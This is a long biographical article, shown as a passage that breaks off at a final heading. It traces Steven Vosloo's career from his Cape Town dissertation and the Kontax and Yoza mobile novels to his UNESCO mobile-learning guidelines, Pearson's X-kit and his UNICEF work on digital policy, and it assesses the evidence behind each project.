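# Steven Vosloo: from mobile literacy in South Africa to digital policy at UNICEF

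## Who is Steven Vosloo, and how did he come to work on technology for social good?

Steven Vosloo, who also writes as Steve Vosloo, is a South African specialist in education technology and digital policy. He works at UNICEF, the United Nations Children's Fund, where he has led the project on artificial intelligence (AI) and children. For about a decade before that, his main subject was mobile learning, the use of phones and other portable devices to learn in or out of school. He published stories for South African teenagers to read on their phones, co-wrote UNESCO's guidelines on mobile learning and ran mobile projects for the publisher Pearson. He had therefore built reading services for teenagers, and read what they wrote back, before he wrote policy on AI and children.

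The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Steven Vosloo*, has the most complete list of his positions, in reverse order from UNICEF to Stanford. It gives the length of one fellowship but no years, so the dates below come mostly from interviews, blog posts and UN documents that show which job he held at a particular time.

| Organisation | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | Reuters Digital Vision fellow | There in 2007, probably from autumn 2006 |
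| Shuttleworth Foundation | Fellow for 21st century learning | From 2008, for three years |
| mLab Southern Africa | Mobile impact evangelist | In post October 2011; no source gives the start |
| UNESCO | Head of the mobile learning programme | In post around 2012; no source gives the start |
| Pearson South Africa | Head of mobile, Innovation Lab | Between the two UNESCO posts; no source gives the start |
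| UNESCO (second time) | Senior project officer | In post around early 2018; no source gives the start |
| UNICEF | Digital policy specialist, later digital foresight and policy specialist | In post November 2024; no source gives the start |

### Commercial internet work, e-government and a critical dissertation

Vosloo began in the commercial internet business and left it after the dot-com crash, the collapse in the value of internet companies that started in 2000. He told the journalist Mandy de Waal that he had always felt drawn to a "career of contribution", but moved to technology for social good only after the crash. This account comes from *Not waiting for the world to change* (de Waal, 2010), a warm profile for the South African site ITWeb. It relies on his memory of events some years earlier and doesn't name the companies he worked for.

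Vosloo seems to have worked next in e-government, the use of digital technology to run public services and inform citizens. In *Steven Vosloo*, a first-person biography in Eventible's speaker directory, he lists it first among the fields he has worked in, before youth and digital media, mobile learning and literacy. He names no employer there either. His views on government technology are much easier to establish, because he wrote a master's dissertation on the subject in the Department of Information Systems at the University of Cape Town.

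Vosloo's dissertation, *A Habermasian-based Critical Discourse Analysis of the ICT Strategies* (2008), analyzes five planning documents from the Centre for e-Innovation, an office of the Western Cape's provincial government. The documents set out how the province could use information and communication technology (ICT) for development. Vosloo criticized technological determinism, in this case the belief that people will develop economically and socially once they have access to computers and networks. He argued that this belief was one cause of the high failure rate of technology projects in poor countries.

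His method came from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone trying to reach an understanding with others implicitly claims that what they say is true and clear, and that they are sincere and entitled to speak. The researchers Cukier, Middleton and Bauer had turned those four claims into questions for testing a text, and Vosloo used a similar list to examine the provincial documents. For truth, he asked which costs and benefits the documents named and what evidence they gave. For sincerity, he looked at metaphors, such as an "ICT revolution", that might offer false assurance. For clarity, he looked for jargon and unexplained terms. For legitimacy, he asked who was speaking, who was silent and whose interests the plans served.

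He found distortions in most of the passages, though he credited the documents with covering training, relevant content and offline government structures as well as equipment. Vosloo admitted that the result depended a good deal on his own judgement. On his second pass through the texts he made new groupings and dropped old ones, and he expected a third or fourth pass to change them again. The questions he wanted the planners to answer will probably hold up better: how spending on ICT compares with spending on education, housing or health, how much it reduces poverty, and what the risks are.

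Those questions apply equally well to phones, which soon became his subject. In the 2010 interview, de Waal reports Vosloo's view that mobile "changes everything" in development work, which is close to the kind of claim he had criticized in the provincial plans. But Vosloo immediately added, in line with his dissertation, that phones were no panacea, that cost and limited infrastructure were still barriers, and that the issue was "effective use" more than access.

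### Stanford and the Digital Hero Book

The Reuters Digital Vision Program, funded by the Reuters Foundation, brought 12 to 15 experienced technologists and social entrepreneurs to Stanford each year to spend nine months working on uses of computing and communications in the developing world. Vosloo's subject there was youth and digital media. A conference biography, OEB's *Steven Vosloo*, dates his fellowship to 2007. On the South African blog site Thought Leader, Vosloo recalled living in San Francisco in 2006, when he first came across Twitter. A fellowship starting in autumn 2006 would fit both dates. The programme closed in 2007, so he was among its last fellows.

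He was still a Cape Town student during this time. The dissertation's bibliography has retrieval dates from early 2005 to the last week of December 2007, and he submitted the dissertation in January 2008, so his work on provincial strategy papers took place both before and after his stay in California.

The Digital Hero Book project led to his next post. A hero book is a short book that a young person writes, illustrates and edits about their own life, focusing on their strengths. Hero books began on paper as a form of "memory work", in which a facilitator sets up a safe space and the participant then tells a story in it. According to The Communication Initiative's *Digital Hero Book Project (DHBP)*, the organisers believed that this builds self-esteem and helps people take control of their lives.

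Vosloo's project moved the practice onto computers. Pupils at Cape Town schools that already had the equipment, and at sites in other countries, were to make digital versions and exchange them with other classes. They could publish on the project's website or on a private one. The organisers went digital to reach more people, because both hero books and digital storytelling had stayed small and existing school computer rooms offered a cheap way to spread them. Khanya, the technology programme of the Western Cape's education department and a partner in the project, also saw a chance to improve computer literacy, teach web publishing and online child safety, and give young people a voice. The other partners were REPSSI, a regional psychosocial support organisation, Molotech and the Center for Digital Storytelling. The team also built an online toolkit that took facilitators through planning,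 making and sharing a simple story, and provided the software they needed.

The Communication Initiative's account of the Digital Hero Book pilot gives no count of pupils or finished books and no measure of whether self-esteem or literacy improved. The project website later closed. The project is therefore better evidence of Vosloo's aims than of what worked. He wanted teenagers to write for other teenagers, and the design depended on schools with working computers.

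### The Shuttleworth Foundation fellowship

Mark Shuttleworth, a South African entrepreneur, set up the Shuttleworth Foundation in 2001 to fund people working on social change. It became known for its fellowships, which paid each fellow the equivalent of a year's salary to develop an unproven idea. The foundation also added at least ten dollars for every dollar a fellow put into a project, and fellows kept the intellectual property. It later announced that it would close by the start of 2024.

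De Waal reports that the foundation, which had funded the Digital Hero Book, invited Vosloo in 2008 to become its fellow for 21st century learning. He stayed three years, according to the World Economic Forum. He called the fellowship a wonderful opportunity to develop an idea, and said it came with heavy pressure to produce something out of the ordinary.

During the fellowship, Vosloo turned from computers to phones because far more South Africans had access to them. He wrote on the Thought Leader blog at the time that only about 10% of South Africans had internet access through a computer, while an estimated 70% had access to a mobile phone. Among young people, he put phone access at about 90%. He warned that exact numbers were hard to find, but the gap is so wide that phones would still have the greater reach even if his estimates were far off. A project that needed a school computer room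 would miss most of the teenagers he wanted to reach, so he developed m4Lit ("mobiles for literacy"), which produced the phone novel *Kontax* and the story library Yoza.

### From mLab to UNESCO, Pearson and back

By October 2011, when TechSmart (2011) interviewed him, he had moved on to mLab Southern Africa, a newly launched centre in Pretoria for people starting mobile technology businesses, where he was "mobile impact evangelist".

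Vosloo next worked for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, whose education work is largely research and advice to governments. Shafika Isaacs, who wrote one of UNESCO's working papers on mobile learning, credits Vosloo and Mark West with the day-to-day running of the series. Her paper drew on a meeting in Paris in December 2011, and UNESCO was then planning further titles for after 2012, so Vosloo was probably there in about 2012. In its biography of him, the World Economic Forum says he established the mobile learning programme, while OEB says in its own that he led it.

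He then went home to run mobile work in Pearson South Africa's Innovation Lab, before returning to UNESCO as a senior project officer. His second UNESCO job was part of a partnership with Pearson on digital services for people with low skills and low literacy. In March and April 2018, Vosloo wrote about that work on ICTworks, a blog on technology in international development, and asked readers to help with UNESCO's guidelines on digital inclusion.

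### UNICEF, and an office with three names

UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, says it works in more than 190 countries and territories. Its work on AI is based on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the 1989 United Nations treaty on children's rights. Vosloo has worked there in research and policy, in an office whose name has changed at least twice.

Vosloo's biographies give different names for his office at UNICEF and different titles for him. The earliest office name is in Tech Policy Press' *Steven Vosloo*, an author biography that describes him as Digital Policy Specialist in the Office of Global Insight and Policy, where he leads the AI for Children Policy project. Metaverse Safety Week's *Steven Vosloo* gives the same title but calls the office UNICEF Innocenti – Global Office of Research and Foresight. The World Economic Forum also uses that office name, places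 him in Florence, and gives his title as Digital Foresight and Policy Specialist. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Steven Vosloo* gives the same title as the Forum and the newest office name, the Office of Strategy and Evidence – Innocenti.

None of these four biographies is dated, though the Forum's page has a 2024 copyright line. The subjects they list for him differ slightly. The metaverse and digital misinformation appear under the second office name, and one biography also lists neurotechnology. Under the third name, those subjects no longer appear, and education technology is listed again alongside AI and digital inclusion.

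Vosloo's latest title with a firm date is Digital Foresight and Policy Specialist. Vosloo (2024) used it in *WSIS+20 Reporting Template*, a form dated 14 November 2024 that he filled in for UNICEF as part of a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. His dissertation had opened with the same summit, as the high point of a field that he thought too ready to assume that technology causes development. FOSI's page gives the same title but no date, and is probably later because it has the newest office name.

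No source gives the year he joined UNICEF. The ICTworks posts suggest he was still at UNESCO in April 2018. He must have joined well before November 2024, because his first office at UNICEF had already changed its name by the time of the Forum's profile.

His outside appointments have included the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity, an expert group. Eventible lists the council as his current position, but that page is also undated, and it places him in the United States while the Forum places him in Italy. He probably sat on the council, but the page is poor evidence that he still does.

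Some biographies of Vosloo are out of date. The clearest case is eLearning Africa's *Steven Vosloo*, a speaker page under the banner of a June 2026 conference in Accra. It places him at UNESCO in France, "currently back" there to study technology for low-skilled users. The text matches the old OEB biography sentence for sentence, so it is more likely that the organisers kept an old entry than that he left UNICEF after 2024 and returned to UNESCO a third time.

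## What did his mobile novels show about reading on phones?

Tens of thousands of South Africans signed up to read Vosloo's mobile novels, or m-novels, on basic phones, and roughly a quarter of them reached the end. It is still unclear whether the stories made anyone a better reader. The results are mostly counts of readers and comments, with some research on teenagers' habits.

Vosloo's starting point, in *Yoza Excites African Teenagers to Love Reading Using Mobile Phones* (2010), was that 90% of urban youth had phones, while 51% of South African households owned no leisure books and only 7% of schools had a working library. The phone figure seems to come from Kreutzer's *Generation Mobile* (2009), a survey of low-income school students in Cape Town, so it may not hold for urban youth across the country. Those students also reported using the internet far more on phones than on computers,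 which mattered more for his plan to publish mobile novels than how many of them had phones.

Teenagers already read and wrote text messages and chats on their phones, but Vosloo worried that they read and wrote nothing long. In his 2011 Mail & Guardian article *Gr8 way 2 read*, he cited classroom research by JET Education Services, which found that two-thirds of learners had completed fewer than three pieces of writing a paragraph or longer in a year. He designed m4Lit to find out whether teenagers would read a longer text on a phone, in conventional English or isiXhosa, and respond in writing.

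### How *Kontax* worked

The Shuttleworth Foundation commissioned Sam Wilson to write *Kontax*, a mystery for readers aged 14 to 16 about teenage graffiti artists in Cape Town. One of them, Sbu, meets a girl at a party, and she disappears, leaving him with her phone. According to Daily Maverick, nobody on her contact list knows her, and she has been getting threatening messages.

The first chapter appeared on 30 September 2009 on kontax.mobi, a website designed for phones that also worked on computers. A new chapter of about 400 words followed every day until there were 21, each in English and isiXhosa. In his Mail & Guardian article *m-Novels* (2009), Vosloo called the story "a sort of youth soap opera". Readers could vote in polls about the plot, comment on each chapter, download wallpapers and enter a competition to propose a sequel in 100 words or fewer.

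The foundation later put the story on MXit, a South African instant-messaging and social network for basic phones that claimed 10 million registered users in 2009. It released the text and images under a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which let anyone copy or rework them if they credited the authors and shared the result on the same terms.

Kayle (2009), in *M-novel takes on printed lit*, mentions a series of fantasy books by Karen Michelle Brooks that MXit had been selling since May, so *Kontax* wasn't South Africa's first m-novel, despite the headline of Creative Commons' *First Mobile Novel Launches in South Africa* (2009). Vosloo made the narrower claim that it was the first m-novel in the world in both English and isiXhosa. The wider model came from Japan, where six of the ten best-selling works of fiction in 2008 had started as m-novels, according to the foundation's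 press release.

The story ran to about 8,400 words, in 21 chapters of 400 words each. It was free, but readers paid their phone company for the data. Design Observer's *Yoza* (2011) put the data cost at around one US cent a chapter, or about 21 cents for the whole story. Vosloo's figure at the time was 6 South African cents a chapter, or R1.26 in all.

Kayle reports a daily prize of R100 in airtime for the best comment on each language's site, enough to pay for the whole story about 80 times, and a prize of R2,000 for the best sequel idea in each language. Some readers were surely commenting to win airtime, so the comments are weaker evidence of enthusiasm than they look.

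### Yoza, the library that followed

A second *Kontax* story came out in May 2010. Readers asked for more stories and other genres, and on 22 August the foundation opened Yoza, a free library of m-novels for 14- to 18-year-olds. *Streetskillz*, by Charlie Human, was a street-soccer story set during that year's World Cup. Fiona Snyckers wrote *Sisterz*, about family secrets and first love, and Edyth Bulbring wrote *Confessions of a Virgin Loser*, about a Johannesburg boy dealing with peer pressure, sex and HIV/AIDS. The stories used conventional spelling except where a character was texting.

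Vosloo's team ran workshops in Gugulethu and Khayelitsha, two Cape Town townships, to ask young people what they wanted to read and on which platform. Readers also used their comments to ask for stories about drugs, teenage pregnancy, careers and money. When one story touched on domestic violence, readers wrote in to support the character and described their own experiences.

Yoza also carried school texts that were out of copyright. Vosloo didn't expect anyone to read all of *Macbeth* on a phone, but a pupil without a textbook could read the scene set for homework. An English teacher at a very poor school in the Western Cape told him she was relieved to find the plays there because some of her pupils had no copies.

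The Praekelt Foundation built the software, which the Shuttleworth Foundation planned to release as open source, according to Bizcommunity's *Yoza m-Novel Library launched*. READ Educational Trust, a literacy organisation, offered prizes for the best comments during its 2010 Readathon. *Kontax* had already reached Kenya through MXit. SouthAfrica.info's *Yoza! M-novels to get teens reading* (2010) reported that Vosloo hoped to publish in all 11 of South Africa's official languages and offered to publish any translation volunteers sent in. By the end of 2010 he had stories in English and isiXhosa, and one in Afrikaans was on the way.

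Funding was the project's weak point from the start. *M4Lit opens mobile novel library* (Kayle, 2010), published three days after the launch, reports that Vosloo was already planning to look for sponsors because the foundation would pay only until the end of February 2011. He approached a bank about a series that would include personal finance lessons in its plot. Yoza was still available on MXit in South Africa and Kenya in April 2011, according to Masters of Media's *The Yoza Project* (2011). By October, Vosloo had moved to mLab.

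It is unclear whether a sponsor took over Yoza or when it stopped publishing. In *Reading on Mobile Phones* (2015), Vosloo recalled that Yoza had been South Africa's only dedicated service of its kind when it opened. He listed FunDza, Nal'ibali and Worldreader as current services, but not Yoza.

FunDza, a non-profit founded in 2011, came closest to continuing the idea. It commissioned stories for teenagers and young adults who had few books, released them a chapter a day on MXit, and ended each chapter with discussion questions. It may have learned from Yoza, but there is no clear sign that Yoza formally handed over to it.

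### How many people read the stories?

Between 2009 and 2011, Vosloo and the foundation gave several figures that seem to contradict each other, mostly because some count sign-ups, some count visits and others count reads.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | First two weeks of *Kontax* | Unique visitors to the mobile website | Kayle |
| 63,000 | By March 2010 | People of any age who signed up for *Kontax* | Engelbrecht |
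| 28,000 | By March 2010 | Those sign-ups who were aged 11 to 18 | Engelbrecht |
| 7,200 | By March 2010 | Estimated teenagers who read the whole story | Engelbrecht |
| 17,000 | Reported February 2011 | Users who opened the full first series | Design Observer |
| 34,000 | First seven months | Reads of the two *Kontax* stories together | Mail & Guardian |
| 60,000 | First year | Reads of all the m-novels | Mail & Guardian |
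| 100,000 | Four months to January 2011 | Unique visitors to Yoza | Mail & Guardian |

*M-learning takes novel approach* (Engelbrecht, 2010), an account of the pilot's findings, gives the most informative figures. Fewer than half of the 63,000 people who signed up were teenagers, and about one in four of those teenagers finished the story. The figure of 17,000 is 27% of all sign-ups, a similar rate, so it is probably the number of people of all ages who finished, including the 7,200 teenagers.

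The figure of 34,000 reads comes from Vosloo's launch article for Yoza in the Mail & Guardian, *A book library on your phone* (2010). He doesn't define a read, but it must mean more than signing up, because the two stories together had far fewer reads than the first had subscribers. The total is twice 17,000, so he may have been counting completed stories, in which case anyone who finished both would count twice.

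In the same article he reported more than 4,000 competition entries and over 4,000 comments. One reader could have written dozens of these, so the figures don't show how many people took part. By January 2011 he put the number of comments at 40,000, including those on a story that also ran on Vodafone Live, and said many were short.

Design Observer compares the 17,000 with the 5,000 sales that make a book a best-seller in South Africa. The comparison favours *Kontax*, because its readers risked about 21 US cents each and had a chance of winning airtime. Still, 17,000 was a good result for an experiment with a single title. If a quarter of the teenagers who sign up for a free 8,400-word story finish it, a small screen doesn't rule out longer reading.

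### Why MXit did better than the website

In his 2011 Mail & Guardian article, Vosloo wrote that his team had surveyed 60 teenagers in the townships of Langa and Gugulethu in 2009. The teenagers read and wrote more on screens than on paper, and their writing was short. A sample this small, from two neighbourhoods, can't represent the 63,000 people who signed up for *Kontax*.

Marion Walton, a media researcher at the University of Cape Town, also gives the figure of around 63,000 in *Mobile literacies* (2014), but she calls them readers, which is too generous if three-quarters of them didn't finish. She focuses mainly on what happened on kontax.mobi, which the project had tried to make an "affinity space", a place where people with a shared interest gather, talk and make things for one another. Walton concludes that the project was less successful at this than at recruiting. Some teenagers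 took part, and she analyzes their wall posts, stories, poems and interviews with each other. But participation was uneven, as on most social media, where a few members do most of the writing.

Her explanation starts with what the teenagers could afford. They had basic phones and prepaid data, and were used to writing short, cheap messages on MXit. A community website with profiles and discussions suits people with better devices and connections. Teenagers also had to register on the new site, while their friends were already on MXit.

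Vosloo's account of the numbers agrees with hers. He told Design Observer that readership exploded once the stories were on MXit, which by then had 15 million subscribers in South Africa. With an audience that large, MXit might have drawn more readers than the website even if the website had been just as cheap and familiar. Whatever the reason, by early 2011 Vosloo's stated policy was to publish "where the kids are at: on MXit".

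### Did the stories improve anyone's reading?

The launch press release announced interviews with Cape Town teenagers before and after *Kontax*, to find out whether it changed their attitudes to reading and writing and what they thought of m-novels. *On a new m-novel* (Crystal, 2009) gives the planned number as 50. Even a clear change in attitude would have been little evidence of a change in reading skill, which the pilot wasn't designed to measure. To measure it, the team would have needed to test the teenagers' reading and compare them with others who hadn't had the stories.

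Vosloo set a different standard, holding that the aim has been achieved if young people read and write on a phone when they wouldn't on paper. Asked to choose between paper and screens, he wanted both, and he backed a campaign for school libraries while arguing that teenagers couldn't wait for it to succeed. In January 2011 he asked, "Has it worked?", and answered "Yes, for now", based on the reads and comments. That answer is fair for reading activity but doubtful for literacy. De Waal's 2010 profile nevertheless presents the project as proof that phones can raise literacy.

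Vosloo told de Waal that South Africa was almost "a nation of latent readers" whom nothing had yet prompted to read, and that m-novels could reach some of them. He said his evidence was readers' comments. One young man had thanked the *Kontax* team because "for the 1st time in years i am reading again". Such comments show that these readers exist but not how many there are, because people who gave up early had little reason to write in.

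By 2015 he was less hopeful about what stories could do by themselves than in 2010, when he had suggested that engaging and accessible content might be enough. Putting titles on phones had not turned every phone owner into "a bookworm", he wrote. Many people hadn't heard of the services, and others still didn't think of themselves as readers. Low-income users also feared that anything online would "eat my airtime", even though he put the cost of an average Yoza chapter at half a US cent. He wanted reading campaigns, more stories in local languages and at different levels, and clearer information about cost.

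FunDza has left better evidence than Yoza. *Mobile phones and reading for enjoyment* analyzes eight months of FunDza's computer logs, covering 65,533 readers. The researchers found positive shifts in reading behaviour. People who took part more also enjoyed reading more, and the longer they read, the more confident they felt about their ability. But feeling more confident doesn't show that they read better, and people who already liked reading may have used the service more.

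### Text-message spelling

Most of the early comments on *Kontax* were in text-speak, with spellings such as "2nite" for "tonight". Many teachers and parents blamed this style for bad spelling. Vosloo had defended it in *Txt savvy 4 2morrow* (2009), published in the Mail & Guardian two months before *Kontax* came out.

His best evidence came from Bev Plester's team in Coventry, which had studied British children aged 10 to 12. The team found that the children's overall use of text spellings was not linked to their spelling scores, but was strongly linked to phonological awareness, the ability to hear the sounds that make up words. That ability is associated with better reading. Vosloo reported that the team's later work pointed to texting as a cause of better reading, and ruled out the simpler explanation that good readers are good texters. He also cited the linguist David Crystal, who argued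 that a 160-character limit makes children write economically and inventively.

Crystal's argument against panic is reasonable, but it doesn't easily apply to *Kontax*, whose readers were older than the British children. Many probably spoke isiXhosa at home and learned English at school. The British children also relied mostly on a few common forms, such as "c" for "see", so they may have had less practice in wordplay than Crystal assumes.

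Vosloo's confidence about text-speak varied more than his evidence did. In October 2009 he wrote that "the jury is out" on whether it harms or helps. A year later he told de Waal that, according to the research, it "can actually improve literacy". He also made a more modest argument in a 2009 paper quoted in *CU2LTR* (2014), a conference paper on texting in English classrooms. He recommended exploring "all avenues that increase youth exposure to text", which doesn't depend on text spellings being beneficial.

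Vosloo wanted teachers to use text-speak to explain that different readers call for different kinds of writing, and he never defended its use in school essays or job applications. He shared an American teacher's exercise in which learners summarized passages of *Richard III* as text messages.

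## What did he do at UNESCO and Pearson, and how did his interests turn to policy on algorithms?

Yoza had lacked secure funding, and Vosloo's next employer, mLab Southern Africa, tried to help mobile entrepreneurs with similar problems. The World Bank's infoDev programme, the Finnish and South African governments and Nokia paid for the lab.

Vosloo told TechSmart that the region had an enormous opportunity in mobile technology, but developers struggled to build lasting businesses, often because they had no clear business model. The lab offered them cheap office space, training, help with business plans, introductions to investors and a range of handsets for testing. Anyone could join for free, but the core services were for paying members. Vosloo was promoting a new lab, so the interview includes no results from its work.

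### The 2013 guidelines on mobile learning

At UNESCO, Vosloo moved from running mobile projects to advising governments about them. He and Mark West wrote UNESCO's *Policy guidelines for mobile learning*, published in 2013 with money from Nokia. They argued that most governments had written their policies on technology in education before mobile phones mattered, and that the few that mentioned phones tended to ban them or treat them as a side issue.

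West and Vosloo consulted experts in more than twenty countries, and representatives of fourteen governments gave advice. UNESCO also put a draft online for public comment. One reader objected that the draft was about "students", although many of its examples involved people outside ordinary schooling. The same reader objected that the only online course platforms it named were North American. The final version refers to learners in the heading on new communities and no longer names the platforms, so the comments may have had some effect.

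The authors listed thirteen benefits of mobile learning. Several came from people having a phone with them, which let them study on a bus, get a quiz marked at once, or keep learning when a flood or war had closed the school. Others, such as savings on textbooks, were more speculative, and the authors admitted that researchers still had to compare the long-term costs.

West and Vosloo's most striking figures come from a UNESCO literacy course for 250 adolescent girls in remote parts of Pakistan. After the course, instructors texted the girls to remind them to practise and to ask them questions. Before UNESCO added the phones, 28% of the girls who finished the course got an A in a follow-up exam, compared with more than 60% afterwards. That is a big difference, but West and Vosloo mention no control group, and the girls were also getting more attention from their teachers. They also credit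 Yoza with creating a community of readers, without mentioning that Vosloo had run it. Walton's research on kontax.mobi was less favourable about the creation of such a community.

West and Vosloo make ten groups of recommendations, starting with policy itself. They advise governments to avoid blanket bans on phones, which they call "blunt instruments", unless there are well-considered reasons for them. Three of the other groups matter most for Vosloo's later work:

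- **Equal access.** Governments can hand out devices, let learners bring their own, or share the cost with them. Bringing your own is quick and cheap for the government, but it leaves out learners without phones and favours those with better phones and data plans. West and Vosloo want governments that choose this model to supply devices and connections to everyone who lacks them. They also suggest subsidies for mobile data.
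- **Teacher training.** The authors think that training teachers often matters more than buying technology, because teachers without guidance use new devices to do what they did before. They want training in teaching methods as well as in operating the devices.
- **Safe use.** West and Vosloo argue that young people use phones whether or not schools ban them, and that a ban takes away the school's chance to teach them how. They name bullying, sexually explicit messages, dangerous strangers and overuse as risks. They prefer rules that encourage healthy habits to rules that teachers have to police.

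UNESCO says this advice draws on fourteen papers and nearly two years of research, but readers can't easily trace its claims to the evidence. The reference list has only four items, none of them about learning: two reports from the mobile industry's association and its partners, a sales forecast for tablets, and a World Health Organization fact sheet on electromagnetic fields. The only source given for the claim that bans don't stop young people from using phones is "data reviewed by UNESCO". The guidelines, which Nokia funded, also include a favourable case study of Nokia Life, the company's paid information service. The recommendations on teachers and access seem sensible anyway, but I'd be cautious about the list of benefits.

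*Applying UNESCO Guidelines on Mobile Learning in the South African Context* (Aluko, 2017) compared UNESCO's ten groups of recommendations with three South African documents on distance education. Only one of the three was an enacted policy, and the country still had no dedicated policy on mobile learning. Aluko judged most of UNESCO's advice sound, but wanted governments to state clearly how they would monitor the effect on students' performance and whether the technology was worth its cost. Some of the advice also fitted South Africa poorly. West and Vosloo worried that fewer women than men owned phones, but in South Africa female subscribers tended to outnumber male ones.

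Aluko compared documents, so her study can't show whether the advice improves learning. Her account of her own university, Pretoria, does support the emphasis on teachers. Staff there found that text messages could give distance students some academic support, but the project stalled, partly because people left and lecturers weren't interested.

UNESCO has since become more cautious about phones in schools. According to The Hindu, its 2023 Global Education Monitoring report backed smartphone bans where technology doesn't improve learning or harms students' well-being. The report cited evidence from 14 countries that just having a phone nearby distracts students. *Banning cellphones in classrooms is not a quick fix for student well-being*, published in The Conversation, points out that some media reduced the report's position to a call for a ban. The 2013 and 2023 positions are compatible,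 because West and Vosloo had accepted bans for good reasons. But UNESCO mainly wanted governments to justify phone bans in 2013, and by 2023 it also wanted them to justify phone use.

The share of countries with a national ban on phones in schools rose from 24% in June 2023 to 58% in March 2026, according to a member of UNESCO's monitoring team quoted in DT Next's *Phone ban in schools in 50% of countries*. These bans differ in scope, and most countries focus on primary schools, according to World Education Blog's *To ban or not to ban?* (2025).

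### X-kit Achieve Mobile

Between his two UNESCO jobs, Vosloo spent two years at Pearson South Africa leading the development of X-kit Achieve Mobile, a phone version of the company's study guides. In *The Design Journey* (2018), Vosloo and Nicola du Toit, the product's user experience designer, describe how the team built it for pupils aged 13 to 18, including many studying in their second or third language.

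The first version was a website in two forms, a basic one for phones such as the Nokia 5130 and a richer one for newer browsers. Pupils chose a subject and topic, then took ten-question multiple-choice quizzes at three levels of difficulty. They could ask for hints and read worked solutions, and they saw their marks at once. Those who scored 80% moved up a level. The software drew on a large pool of questions, so pupils could practise the same topic again with new ones.

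The team tested questions on only 12 pupils at one Cape Town school and settled on a length of 100 to 130 words, breaking longer questions into parts. Pupils liked the ready-made avatars, which the team had chosen because Pearson's lawyers were worried about children uploading photographs. Few used the buttons for sharing results on Facebook or Twitter.

Unlike Yoza, X-kit charged for most of its content. IT-Online's *Matric students turn to mobile learning* (2015) gives the price as R5 a topic, payable from airtime. The team expected many pupils to have no airtime, so a pupil entered the phone number of a parent or teacher, who confirmed the payment by text message.

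The team then added features that let teachers set quizzes as homework and see which pupils had finished and what they found hard. At a pilot school in Johannesburg, teachers needed repeated training, visits and reminders, and they wanted to write their own quizzes as well as assign Pearson's. In 2015 the team began building an Android app that worked offline, because users had complained about the cost of data even though the website used little of it.

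Offline use didn't solve every connection problem. At a no-fee school in a poor part of the Eastern Cape, an enthusiastic mathematics teacher helped to sign up pupils in Grades 11 and 12. Most had at least a basic phone but no data. The team brought a 3G router, but the local network was too unreliable to get everyone online easily. These pupils had the greatest need for extra material because their school had few textbooks and little equipment.

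Vosloo and du Toit report that 55% of users initially took at least one free quiz. They hoped to raise this to 80% by cutting the number of clicks needed to start, but they don't give the result. They also don't say how many people signed up, how many paid or whether anyone's marks improved. One of their lessons was to collect less data, because the team used only about 20% of the reports it had built. They recommended choosing a few questions first, then building reports to answer them.

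### Digital tools for people with low literacy

Vosloo was probably back at UNESCO by February 2017, when he asked ICTworks readers to propose digital tools for people with low skills and low literacy. Pearson, his former employer, supported the work. He wrote a review of the field, *Digital Inclusion for Low-skilled and Low-literate People* (2018), with Ronda Zelezny-Green and Gráinne Conole, and fourteen case studies with Nathan Castillo.

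Vosloo's ICTworks column on the first ten cases, *Six Digital Inclusion Insights*, includes several examples of designers discovering what their users couldn't do. A health service in Zambia added audio after finding that its audience couldn't read its text messages. MIRA Channel, a service for mothers in India, Afghanistan and Uganda, asked the mothers' adolescent children to help them use it. In Ghana, farmers with little or no literacy recorded their own advice on an audio device called Talking Book. Vosloo compared the farmers with the teenagers who had commented on his mobile novels eight years earlier, because neither group fitted the usual picture of digital content creators.

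He then wrote UNESCO's guidelines, *Designing Inclusive Digital Solutions and Developing Digital Skills* (2018). As in 2013, UNESCO consulted experts and published a draft for comment. But these guidelines were mainly for the companies, charities and agencies that build digital tools, and secondarily for policymakers. Vosloo named Google and Facebook among the providers he hoped to reach.

The six guidelines for designers are to work with users, build around their digital skills, write clear and relevant content, choose suitable media and interfaces, provide continuing support, and keep measuring and improving. Vosloo expected that a tool people with low literacy can use might help them earn a living or look after their health. He also expected that using it would make them more skilled and confident, which would lead them to use technology more.

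Vosloo also warned designers not to trust polite feedback. People with low literacy often tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. He cited a study in which this bias was five times as strong when the interviewer was a foreigner with an interpreter.

The weakest part of his argument is the claim that people gain skills by using the tools. Vosloo wanted designers to treat users as learners and measure their skills, but UNESCO had found few projects that did so. His main example was Medic Mobile, which trained 500 community health workers in Nepal and recorded gains of 40 to 45% in tasks such as finding a particular text message. The tests came before and after a training course, so they are evidence of learning from training more than from everyday use. UNESCO had also picked the fourteen projects for their innovative approaches, so they don't show how often similar projects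 fail.

### The turn towards algorithms

In his December 2017 column on the case studies, Vosloo was still mostly enthusiastic about collecting users' data. He described a company in rural India that tracked how farmers used its crop apps, which let it spot likely disease outbreaks and might give it something to sell. He noted that Facebook's users also unwittingly supply data to its advertising algorithms, and he raised no objection to either practice.

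He soon became more wary. Later that month he wrote about misinformation, and in March 2018 he published two columns on public bodies' use of algorithms. On 21 April, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, Vosloo asked when people working on technology for development would face a similar scandal. He was still writing about refugees' education and African start-ups in the same months, so his interests were widening. He was also writing guidelines for UNESCO at the time, but the columns carried a note that the opinions were his own.

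In *Every Big Data Algorithm Needs a Data Storyteller and Data Activist*, Vosloo (2018) argued that people trust algorithms because they trust mathematics, and often can't check them. He took this point from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, about the harm done by flawed models. American public agencies were already using algorithms in criminal justice and teacher evaluation. He wanted algorithmic accountability, which would require those who use such systems to explain them, open them to scrutiny and answer for their effects.

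He proposed that an organisation that analyses large amounts of data should have a "data storyteller" to explain to the public how it reached its conclusions. He also proposed that an organisation that relies on someone else's analysis should act as a "data activist" and ask where the data came from, how it was checked for bias and how the method works. In his dissertation, he had put similar questions to the Western Cape's planners about evidence, jargon and who was speaking.

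Both roles belong to organisations, and Vosloo gave no role to the people an algorithm judges. He did mention a proposal from the research institute AI Now to give the public more chance to dispute results. A reader, Nancy MacPherson, went further in the comments, where she wanted the people affected to help interpret the data and pointed out that many marginalised people don't appear in it at all.

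### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

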